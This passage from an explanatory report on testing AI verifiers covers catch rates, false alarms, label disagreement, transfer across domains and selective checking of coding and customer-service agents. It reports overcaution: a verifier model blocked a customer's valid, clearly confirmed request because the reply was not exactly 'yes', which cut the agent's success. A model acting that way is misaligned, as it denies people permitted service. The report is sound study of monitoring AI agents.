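b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

A verifier with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, checking 10,000 steps at a base rate of 1%, would flag 80 of the 100 faulty steps and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about 14% of its flags would be right. At Hard2Verify's base rate, 92% of its flags would be right. At a 1% base rate, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for half of its flags to be right.

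False alarms also add up over a solution. As calculated earlier, a verifier that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 64% of sound 20-step solutions. To bring that 64% down to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 400. Fewer solutions are affected if the false alarms cluster in a few of them, which a deployer can check by counting flagged solutions as well as flagged steps.

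In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found this effect in tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. They tested 13 independent tools on a mix of real, fabricated and incorrect bibliography entries, and false alarm rates ranged from 4% to 70%. They then worked out what would happen if 2% of references were bad, a plausible rate for conference submissions. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them bad.

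| Verifier | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

About one in every 6 to 10 references flagged by the best independent verifiers is actually bad, compared with fewer than one in 35 for the most aggressive. Each flag is an accusation against a named author, so somebody has to check it. Lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad references, but its false alarm rate was very high because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it. The combination in the last row avoids this by sending only uncertain entries to the language model. Its figures are probably optimistic, since the researchers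 developed the rule-based checker alongside the benchmark.

The choice of score could mislead a buyer. On the benchmark, where over half of the entries are bad, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher ordinary F1 (0.73) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.63). Balanced F1 reverses the order, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 0.45 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.63. Neither score accounts for the base rate of bad work in the deployment, so a deployer still has to estimate it, for example by having experts read a random sample of ordinary work.

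### How many known errors a test needs

A test of a verifier's catch rate needs enough faulty steps, regardless of how many sound ones it contains. A verifier with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n known errors. For 300 errors and a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so catching all 300 supports a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, when a verifier misses none of n errors, the upper limit on its miss rate at this confidence level is about 3/n, so catching all of 30 errors supports only a miss rate below about 10%. A single miss in 300 errors raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

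Less demanding claims can be tested with fewer errors. A measured catch rate of 80% has an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way with 100 errors, and about 4 points with 400. A deployer who wants a separate catch rate for each kind of error needs a separate sample of each kind.

These calculations treat errors as independent, but errors in the same solution are not. Hard2Verify's 780 faulty steps come from 200 solutions, and many are faulty only because an earlier step was. Wang, Singh and colleagues therefore estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole solutions, and got margins of error of 3 to 7 points for single models. The half-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is far too small to show which is better.

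If 1% of steps contain errors, experts must read about 30,000 steps to find 300 natural errors. Planting errors takes much less work, but the catch rate then applies only to the kinds of mistake the tester thought of. Past corrections are a useful compromise. Barkallah and colleagues collected, from 100 research papers, 109 errors that mathematicians had later acknowledged. Such a collection gives a reasonable estimate of the catch rate but a poor estimate of the false alarm rate, because some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has reported. An insurer could measure the catch rate on settlements that customers successfully disputed, and the false alarm rate on a random sample of claims that an adjuster has fully checked.

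A measurement can also go out of date without any announced change. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, and its false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. They attribute such shifts to drift in the hosted service. Rewording the prompt moved false alarm rates by 10 to 37 points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A deployer should test the exact prompt it will use and repeat the test periodically.

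### When the experts disagree

A test can't be more accurate than its labels. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had two groups of people decide independently whether research reports and records of coding agents met 2,458 specific requirements. The researchers had already removed ambiguous requirements and trained the hired annotators, yet the groups agreed on only 90.4% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.808. It is

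κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, here about 50%.

After the researchers settled the disagreements, the human labels had an average balanced accuracy of 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding. The best models scored 94.7% and 89.4%. Once a verifier reaches this level, some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, and a better verifier might not score higher.

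Wrong labels especially distort the results when errors are rare. If 1% of steps are faulty and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the sound ones as faulty, about half of the steps labelled faulty are actually sound. A perfect verifier would then appear to miss about half of the errors. A second expert should therefore confirm every labelled error before it is used in a test.

It can be hard to tell a verifier's mistakes from a benchmark's flaws, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' own benchmark shows. All four commercial models they tested gave at least one wrong label on the same 26 of its 200 proofs. One of these proofs stops before reaching its conclusion, and the benchmark counts the last step as an error even though that step only defines a symbol. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Claude Opus 5 audited a sample of the data without seeing the labels, and in each of the two most common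 categories of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' small verifier scored 74.7% on this benchmark, against 71.7% to 80.3% for the commercial models, but it had trained on data with the same conventions.

Experts can also disagree because they follow different rules. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count a true but unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. They suspect this difference explains much of their verifier's lower score on ProcessBench, though they haven't tested it directly. In citation checking, some people consider a real paper listed under the wrong conference a fabrication, while others consider it a slip. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that changing the definition changed which verifier ranked first.

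A deployer needs to settle such questions in writing before anyone labels a step. If qualified experts still disagree after discussing a step, marking it as disputed and reporting results with and without disputed steps is more honest than forcing a verdict.

### The first visible error and its origin

Suppose the model misreads the damage report in step 1 and writes that the owners had been away for three weeks instead of three months. In step 5 it concludes that the 60-day exclusion doesn't apply. An adjuster who knows that the payment should be zero may blame step 5, where the error becomes visible. But step 5 follows correctly from step 1, so the model would probably give the same answer if asked to redo only step 5.

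Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that checkers working forward through a solution often make this mistake. Such a checker asks only whether the problem and the earlier steps support the current one. A faulty step can look plausible at that point and cause a contradiction only later. Their method, PRO, looks in both directions:

1. It asks whether the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one.
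2. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, PRO divides that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks it again.
3. It draws up a shortlist of steps where the error may have begun, including the one where it became visible.
4. It rewrites each candidate and tests whether the inconsistency goes away, then uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

PRO's advantage over a forward-only checker depends on how many later steps an error can affect. In sums where each result feeds into the next, both scored over 98% at a depth of two, but at a depth of eight PRO scored 57% and the forward-only checker 47%. On ProcessBench's short school problems, PRO located more first errors with three of the four models tested and the same number with the fourth, but the gains were at most 6 points. Where the gain was largest, the share of sound solutions accepted fell from 97% to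 91%.

In tests with planted errors on 450 medical reasoning traces, the forward-only checker built on Qwen2.5-32B located 28% of first errors and PRO located 40%. However, PRO accepted only 71% of sound traces, compared with 82% for the forward-only checker. These are older models, and newer ones might do better with either method, but PRO still missed or misplaced 60% of first errors, which makes it a weak guide to where a repair should start.

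First-error scores treat a flag one step late as a complete miss. This is too harsh if the flag only has to stop a payment, since a late flag still stops it. If the system will use the flag to decide where the model should resume, the tester should also record how many steps each flag is from the labelled first error. When a checker is usually one step late, a small change may be enough, such as restarting the model one step earlier. When it is often ten steps late, resuming at the flag leaves most of the faulty reasoning in place.

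## Testing whether a verifier works in a new domain

Most of the evidence for process checks comes from mathematics, where solutions proceed in explicit steps and experts usually agree on which step is wrong. Insurance claims are less clear-cut, because two experienced adjusters may read the same clause differently. *PRO-Step* (2026) says that when a model works from retrieved documents, a verifier has to check both that each step follows logically and that the documents support it.

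*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well verifiers trained on mathematics work in other subjects. The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote for its answer counted in proportion to the lowest score the verifier gave any of its steps. Compared with an unweighted vote, weighting by the Qwen team's process reward model raised accuracy by 4.8 points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by less than 0.4 in law, philosophy and history. Each subject had about 150 questions, so 0.4 points is less than one question.

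### Four kinds of verifier in 14 subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) compared four kinds of verifier built from the same base models. Two of them, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, give only scores. The process reward model's rating for a solution was its lowest step score. The other two are generative. The step verifier gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first one it judges wrong, while the whole-solution verifier gives one verdict on the answer.

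In mathematics, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Both generative verifiers picked answers better than the process reward model did, and the one that judges whole solutions was slightly better than the one that judges each step. So even in mathematics, judging steps separately helped only the verifiers that output just a score.

For the other subjects, the verifiers learned from about 84,000 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. Five models then wrote solutions to 2,063 other questions, and each verifier picked one solution per question. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the five models.

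| How the system chose | From 4 solutions | From 16 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| Outcome reward model | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Process reward model | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Generative step verifier | 60.9% | 65.5% |
| Generative whole-solution verifier | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Perfect choice | 71.4% | 83.5% |

The generative whole-solution verifier did best for all five models. The generative step verifier did as well as the two scoring models when choosing from 16 solutions. Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive, which is fair when it chooses from four.

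The generative whole-solution verifier also came first on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams), both generative verifiers clearly beat the scoring models. The whole-solution version beat the step version on one small model's solutions and roughly tied with it on another's. There is less evidence for medicine and law than for the 14 subjects, because Lee and colleagues left out solutions from the other three models, which performed very poorly on these exams even compared with random guessing.

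Better choices took more computation. The generative whole-solution verifier wrote ten analyses of each solution and took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either scoring model. The generative step verifier was faster, at 0.031 seconds, because it stops early. For an insurer checking one settlement at a time, either delay would be trivial compared with the time an adjuster spends.

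A whole-solution verifier still reads the steps. The generative version is prompted to verify the solution step by step before giving its verdict. In some of the mathematics solutions, the researchers kept the final step but replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. Both whole-solution verifiers then did much worse, so they had been relying on more than the final answer.

However, like the best-of-eight test described earlier, these tests count only right final answers. An insurer that cares only about payments can rely on the results, but one that must also give customers the right reasons needs to know how often a verifier finds the faulty step, which Lee and colleagues did not measure.

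### Why judging steps separately did worse

One of the explanations Lee and colleagues offer is that a model can make a mistake, correct it and still reach the right answer. Process reward models are usually trained to treat every step after an error as wrong, and the generative step verifier stops at the first error. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a faulty step but end in the right answer. Both step verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions. Larger versions did even worse, while larger whole-solution verifiers did better.

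Lee and colleagues treat all of these solutions as recoveries, but their definition also covers solutions in which the model never noticed its mistake and the mistake happened not to matter, as with the storm clause. Anyone who needs sound reasoning would want a verifier to reject those, so the step verifiers were probably right about some of the solutions that counted against them.

Length is another explanation, since a verifier that judges more steps has more chances to misjudge one. Lee and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, under these assumptions:

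- The verifier multiplies its step scores to get the solution's score.
- A right final answer means that every earlier step was right.
- The step scores contain at least a certain amount of random error on average.
- Errors in nearby steps can cancel only up to a limit, and errors in distant steps are uncorrelated.

If each step adds an independent error of similar size to the logarithm of a solution's score, the expected squared error in that logarithm grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if the error per step has a standard deviation of 0.2, the score of a 4-step solution will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, and that of a 25-step solution by a factor of about 2.7.

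The theorem also gives whole-solution verifiers an error bound that doesn't depend on length. This is close to an assumption, because the proof takes for granted that their random error stays bounded at any length. In practice, longer solutions could also be harder to judge as a whole. The theorem also rules out recoveries, the researchers' other main explanation. The main experiments used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, though this made little difference to the results.

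The measurements only partly support an effect of length. Both step verifiers lost more accuracy on long solutions than the whole-solution verifiers did. Across the 14 subjects, the generative step verifier's advantage over a majority vote tended to be smaller where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), but the process reward model's advantage had almost no correlation with length (−0.06).

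Noisy labels may also have hurt. Lee and colleagues reused data from Zeng and colleagues, who had used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the steps. When Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of these solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the labels that called a solution correct and 70% of those that reported an error, so about three quarters of the whole set is probably labelled correctly. The model had been given the reference answers and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. Without either, its agreement with the hand check on the solutions it had originally called correct fell from 83% to 7%. This drop matters for using such a model as a live verifier, because live work has no reference answer.

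Lee and colleagues randomly flipped labels in mathematics data and showed that the process reward model is sensitive to label noise. But when they replaced 60% of the labels in the multi-subject data with ones from a newer model, the process reward model's accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.6%, still below the generative whole-solution verifier's 70.0%. Either the new labels were also noisy, or label noise explains only part of the gap.

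The last possible explanation is how the training data were filtered, though this is probably not the main cause. Generative verifiers train on another model's analyses, which the researchers keep only if the verdicts match the labels. For the step verifier, every verdict up to the first error has to match, which is less likely in longer solutions. The filter kept 28% of solutions for the step verifier (only 13.5% in engineering) and 51% for the whole-solution verifier. The step verifier therefore trained on shorter solutions than those in the test, and it gained least in the subjects where this mismatch was largest. But loosening the filter to keep 45.5% of solutions raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%.

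The study has other limits. All the verifiers were trained to imitate examples, whereas Fan and colleagues' TIPS was trained with rewards. Training changed only a small set of added parameters, and none of the verifiers could use tools such as a search engine. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, and the models that answered them are now old. The exact ranking may not hold for a current model writing a legal memo, but the broader finding that an advantage measured in mathematics can disappear in other domains is more likely to hold.

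### Step verifiers designed for more subjects

Three projects report process reward models that work better outside mathematics. Each makes a different change, but none of their multi-subject tests directly addresses the issue Lee and colleagues raised.

To build VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues further trained a mathematics process reward model on the multi-subject solutions described above. In law, it improved on a majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen team's mathematics model. But Lee and colleagues trained their process reward model on the same data in much the same way, and it did no better than an outcome reward model. The benefit therefore seems to have come from training on more subjects, not from labelling the steps.

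*ContextPRM* (2025) introduces a process reward model that reads only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary one reads all the steps so far. It judges whether the current step follows soundly from the previous one. GPT-4o mini relabelled Zeng and colleagues' data for this task and found errors in 25% of the solutions originally labelled entirely correct. In nine subjects far from mathematics, the new model beat a majority vote by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM, but in mathematics it did about 2 points worse than VersaPRM. The new labels and the new input each added only about a point over VersaPRM when used alone, so most of the gain required both.

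The paper attributes this success to learning a logical flow common to all subjects, but some of its examples suggest a simpler explanation, that stricter labels may have taught ContextPRM to give factual claims lower scores. In one example, a model was asked which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation, and it answered biotin instead of riboflavin. The mistake was factual rather than logical, and ContextPRM gave that step a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98.

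The method also has a weakness in its labels, which mark every step after the first error as wrong. The verifier's input goes back only one step and can leave out that error, so the verifier learns to reject some transitions that are sound given its input.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what a step score means. Their conditional reward model estimates h(t), the chance that step t puts the solution beyond reach of the right answer, given that no earlier step has. The chance that a solution of T steps ends correctly is then

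S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

Training raises S(T) for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong answers. When the answer is wrong, training also teaches the model where the solution first went wrong. After training on Zeng and colleagues' data, the model picked from 64 solutions per question in five subjects. It beat an ordinary process reward model by 6.1 points in physics and by 2.0 to 3.6 points in biology, business, health and history.

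This approach handles recoveries because it doesn't penalize a mistake if the solution still reaches the right answer. For the same reason, it trains the verifier to accept every step of a solution with the right answer, including a step that cites the storm clause. It also relies on multiplying step scores, which is the case that Lee and colleagues' theorem covers.

Neither ContextPRM nor the conditional reward model was compared with an outcome reward model or a generative verifier in these multi-subject tests. On the Llama model's solutions, Lee and colleagues' generative whole-solution verifier beat a majority vote by 12.4 points across all 14 subjects, while ContextPRM beat it by 6.3 points across its nine subjects when picking a single solution. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ and Lee and colleagues used a larger verifier, but it gives no reason to think that ContextPRM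 or the conditional reward model would overturn Lee and colleagues' ranking of verifiers.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tests whether a verifier finds the first error, which is closer to what a deployer who needs sound steps would want to know. On multi-subject solutions, a verifier trained on step labels had a balanced F1 of 49.5. One trained only on whether each solution contained any faulty step reached 46.0, so step labels added little. Both rejected far too many error-free solutions to be usable as they stood, accepting only 36% and 33% of them respectively.

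### Tests in medicine, law and finance

Medicine has the most detailed benchmark, *MedPRMBench*. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it by taking questions from seven medical datasets and having language models plant errors in sound reasoning. There are 14 kinds of error, including skipped safety checks, invented findings and neglected alternative diagnoses. In one case, step 5 contains an invented blood test result, but the reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour. A team of 86 physicians reviewed the material. The test set has 6,500 questions with about 114,000 labelled steps.

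The table shows how several verifiers did on the corrupted solutions. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published scores and the share of faulty steps.

| Verifier | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 79% | about 25% |
| QwQ-32B with a prompt | 86% | 84% |
| Med-PRM, a released medical process reward model | 84% | about 60% |
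| Best process reward model for mathematics | 32% | about 6% |
| Small Qwen model trained on MedPRMBench | 76% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the 20 prompted models, with an overall score of 75.4%. Med-PRM caught slightly more errors, but it also flagged most sound steps, so a hospital could hardly use it. Training on a medical subject evidently doesn't guarantee good results on a different set of medical records. The mathematics model missed two thirds of the clinical errors. Zheng and colleagues included it only after confirming that it still worked on mathematics problems, so a faulty setup is an unlikely explanation.

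Transfer from medicine to mathematics was better. The small Qwen model trained on MedPRMBench had no labelled mathematics steps in its training data, yet its score on ProcessBench rose from 10.8 to 55.3, close to that of a Qwen model trained on PRM800K. But a Llama model with the same medical training reached only 25.2, even though it did slightly better than the Qwen model on medicine. A verifier's score in one domain is therefore a poor predictor of its score in another.

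Even the model trained for this benchmark missed many errors of some types. It caught 98% of steps with wrong quantities but only 69% of those with missed safety checks and 53% of those with missing prerequisites. Including solutions with missed safety checks in the training data raised the catch rate for that error by 20 points, while the share of sound solutions wrongly flagged rose by 1.6 points.

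These scores probably overstate how well every verifier in the table would do on ordinary work. Language models inserted the errors, and about a third of the steps in the corrupted solutions are faulty, far more than in ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the cases without that support, 1,600 of about 15,000. Physicians and models disagreed on the dropped cases, which may well be the ones where a hospital most needs to know how its verifier behaves.

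*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers more fields and shows how often experts disagree. In one of its datasets, language models wrote arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, and at least two specialists independently reviewed every sentence. Legal sentences had three reviewers and count as flawed if at least two objected. In the other fields, both reviewers had to object.

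| Field | Sentences | Sound | Only one reviewer objected | Flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract law | 268 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

In surgery, 44% of the criticised sentences were criticised by only one person. Recchia and colleagues left disputed sentences out of their tests, as many benchmarks do, so the scores cover only the clearer cases, while a deployed verifier also has to judge the disputed ones.

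Experts and models were also better at noticing that something was wrong than at identifying the flaw. An expert classified 90% of the legal sentences correctly but described the same flaw as the reference reviewer in only 59% of the flawed ones. Agreement was lowest for explanations of code that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Experts identified the reference flaw in only 26% of these. A reviewer who accepts a verifier's flag should therefore still check the reason it gives.

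There is much less evidence for law and finance. Recchia and colleagues' legal data cover only ten questions. LEXam and the law, business and economics sections of MMLU-Pro have more, but tests of verifiers on them mostly measure only whether final answers are correct. Mishra and colleagues' work on civil procedure and Guan and colleagues' work on company filings, both described earlier, are closer to real tasks, but neither provides a large set of expert-labelled steps. A law firm or bank will learn more from a few hundred of its own records than from any of these benchmarks.

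### Five changes that can break a verifier

A new domain usually differs from the old one in several ways. If an insurer moves a verifier from home claims to car claims and upgrades its model in the same month, either change could cause a fall in the share of errors the verifier catches. Testing the changes separately shows which one caused it.

| What changes | Insurance example | How to test it separately |
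| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Home claims to car claims | Keep the model and format, and match claims by length |
| Length | 5 steps to 40 | Group claims of the same type by number of steps |
| Style | A form with numbered entries to free-flowing notes | Rewrite the same steps in the new style |
| Kind of error | Wrong sums to missed exclusions | Measure a catch rate for each kind |
| Model being checked | An old model to its successor | Have both models settle the same claims |

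A verifier trained on one formal subject can still do poorly on another. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a step verifier on 20,000 examples of symbolic logic. Its score on the mathematics problems in ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to only 19.2.

The effect of writing style is harder to isolate. Zheng and colleagues' trained model caught 81% of the faulty steps in reasoning that experts had originally written, but 69% in reasoning that a language model had generated. The two kinds of reasoning also came from different sets of questions, so subject or difficulty could explain part of the gap. Rewriting the same records in both styles would avoid that problem, as long as someone checks that the rewriting didn't add or remove errors.

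Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier can help less when the model being checked changes. Their verifiers were trained only on solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 16 solutions to choose from, the process reward model beat a majority vote by 7.3 points on that model's answers, but by only 0.6 points on those of the 70-billion-parameter version. A perfect verifier could have added 18 points on the larger model's answers, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. The generative whole-solution verifier's advantage also shrank, from 12.4 to 4.0 points.

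### Validating a verifier on local records

An organisation can find out whether a verifier works on its own tasks with a fairly simple test:

1. **Decide what the test must show.** Write down what counts as an error, how to divide records into steps, and whether the verifier has to find the faulty step or only stop the answer. Set the pass mark now, before anyone has seen a result.
2. **Sample live records.** Draw one sample at random from everything the model produces, including records that the verifier would pass, to measure false alarms. Keep a separate set of known errors from complaints and corrections to measure the catch rate.
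3. **Have two experts label every record.** They should work independently, with the source documents but without the verifier's verdicts. A third expert can settle disagreements, but the original labels are worth keeping because they show how far qualified people agree.
4. **Run the verifier exactly as it will run in use.** Use the same prompt, model version and documents, and run a simpler alternative on the same records.
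5. **Compare the results with published scores and with the pass mark.**

What the experts know about the model can affect their labels. Partway through one of Recchia and colleagues' medical studies, the clinicians learned that the model got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, though the others' rates hardly changed. The later questions were also different, so the new information may not have caused the drop, but the possibility is a good reason to give every expert the same background information from the start.

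A prompt that asks a strong language model for one verdict on the whole answer is a sensible alternative to include in step 4. Given Lee and colleagues' results, it may do better than a specialised step verifier if the system only has to stop bad answers. The insurer can also easily copy their test with replaced steps by keeping each payment but swapping in the reasoning from an unrelated claim. If a verifier still passes the record, it isn't checking the reasoning.

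Published scores are useful mainly for finding out why a verifier fails. An organisation can first run the verifier on the public benchmark. If the result doesn't match the published score, the problem is probably in the prompt or software. If the result matches but the verifier does much worse on local records, one of the five changes above is the more likely cause. The comparison should use catch rates and false alarm rates, not accuracy or ordinary F1.

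The pass mark should depend on how many missed errors and false alarms the organisation can tolerate. Suppose the insurer settles 1,000 claims a week, 2% of them wrongly, and can accept six missed errors. The verifier then has to catch at least 14 of the 20 wrong settlements, a catch rate of 70%. If adjusters have time to review 60 flagged claims a week and 14 of those flags are true, the verifier can raise at most 46 false alarms among the 980 correctly settled claims, a false alarm rate of about 4.7%.

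Suppose the verifier catches 80 of 100 wrong settlements in the test and flags 8 of 400 sound ones. Allowing for sample size, the true catch rate is probably at least 72% and the true false alarm rate at most about 4%, so the verifier passes. If it had caught only 72, its measured catch rate would still be above the required minimum, but its true rate could easily be 63%, and the insurer would need more test cases or a better verifier.

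A verifier can pass overall and still miss most errors of one kind. If 20 of the 100 wrong settlements were missed exclusions and the verifier caught only 8 of those, the insurer shouldn't rely on it for exclusions, however well it does on the rest. It could have an adjuster check for exclusions and use the verifier for the other steps. When the insurer sets the pass mark, it should also list the kinds of error that matter most and give each a minimum catch rate, so that it doesn't choose the groups after seeing the results.

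## Choosing which steps to check and what a failed check triggers

Once a verifier has passed a test on local records, the deployer must decide which steps the verifier will read and what happens when it flags one. The verifier could check every step, check at fixed intervals, or check only before actions with real consequences. Alternatively, a verifier that needs little compute could decide when to call one that needs more.

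### Comparing the options on coding tasks

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) compared several of these options directly. It tested an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. To check a step, the system had the agent propose several next actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and a model chose one of them.

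In a preliminary study, the agent's own model chose among five candidates at each checked step. Resource use is relative to running the agent without checks.

| Which steps were checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
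| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Wrapping up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Each row with checks comes from a single run. The placement in the last row solved three more tasks than checking every step, but the agent's results without checks had a spread of 1.4 points across three runs. The study therefore doesn't show that one placement solves more tasks than another, but it does show that checking every step cost far more for no visible gain. The costs leave out the model that identified the agent's current phase.

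When the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was told to make them diverse, it solved only 69% to 70% of the tasks. The size of this difference makes it harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers then trained SWE-Verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 actions that GPT-5.6 had scored after seeing what each one did. SWE-Verifier scores the agent's first proposal. If the score is high enough, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and SWE-Verifier picks the best of the three candidates. The table shows results for two agents, with the spread across runs after each ± sign.

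| Method | MiniMax: solved | Cost | DeepSeek: solved | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Every step, agent's own model chooses | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Three full runs, agent's own model chooses one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Selected steps, small model before training | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
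| Selected steps, SWE-Verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier checked fewer than 4% of steps and solved about nine more tasks out of 500 with MiniMax. If each average covers three runs, as the baseline's does, that gain is a little under twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The similar gain with DeepSeek makes it more likely that the effect is real, though small. The researchers also chose the score threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may inflate the results. The small model did nearly as well before training, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking selectively.

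More checking can lower the solve rate. On those 202 tasks, the rate was 68.5% with no checks, 72.3% when one version of SWE-Verifier checked about 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when it checked all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier may be poor at ranking nearly identical actions because it learned from very different ones.

Their cost formula starts with what the agent normally spends on reading its history and writing actions. At each checked step, every extra candidate adds the full price of writing a new action and a discounted price for rereading the history. The formula also adds the cost of the verifier's own reading and writing. If better actions shorten the run, all of these costs shrink in proportion. Finally, the formula adds the cost of deciding which steps to check.

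Suppose reading costs the agent four times as much as writing, rereading gets an 80% discount, and the verifier's writing costs twice as much as the agent's. With three candidates, checking every step multiplies the total cost by 2.9, so it would have to shorten runs by 66% to pay for itself. Checking 5% of steps multiplies the total cost by 1.1, excluding the cost of selecting them, and would have to shorten runs by 9%. The largest reduction in run length in the main tests was 19%. The reported costs for SWE-Verifier also exclude its own computation, because it is small enough to run locally.

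The study does not show whether selective checking prevents harm, because it measured only whether the agent solved the problem. An agent that deleted a file and later restored it could still count as successful. The system also has no way to refuse. Under one of its prompts, the verifier must pick the "least harmful option" even if every candidate is invalid. Checking only 4% of steps is a useful way to save money when someone can undo the agent's work, but the study does not justify doing so for an agent that makes payments.

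### Checks before an action takes effect

If an agent can cause harm, a thorough check makes the most sense just before an action that is hard to reverse. Simple checks by a program take so little compute that they can run before every action.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such a program on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. Checking the syntax and whether the named program exists caught half of all the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from checking command options against incomplete help texts. A deployer could therefore block commands that fail the reliable checks and just look more closely at those that fail the options check. These results cover only malformed commands, and a valid command can still do harm, such as deleting the wrong folder.

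Checking meaning is harder. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a language-model verifier that reviews an agent's actions before they change a customer's records. In one case, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a 200-dollar gift card covered a 192-dollar fare difference, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. The verifier had relied on the agent's figures when it should have required a result from the booking system.

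The verifier also blocked valid requests. It once rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't replied with exactly "yes". The agent completed that task in one of four trials with the verifier and in all four without it.

A check just before payment has to cover the earlier steps that the payment depends on. A check of only the final instruction to pay 2,700 dollars can't detect an exclusion that an earlier step missed.

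### Accept, reject or escalate

A verifier that gives scores can sort answers into three groups with two thresholds. Suppose the insurer pays a settlement immediately if it scores above 0.90, returns it to the model if it scores below 0.20, and sends everything in between to an adjuster. A week with 980 right settlements and 20 wrong ones might look like this:

| Score | Right | Wrong | What happens |
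| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.90 | 900 | 4 | The insurer pays |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | 75 | 8 | An adjuster reviews the claim |
| Below 0.20 | 5 | 8 | The model tries again |

The system pays 4 of the 20 wrong settlements (20%) without review, but those 4 are only 0.4% of the 904 unreviewed payments. A promised "error rate" could refer to either figure, so a deployer needs to know which one a method limits.

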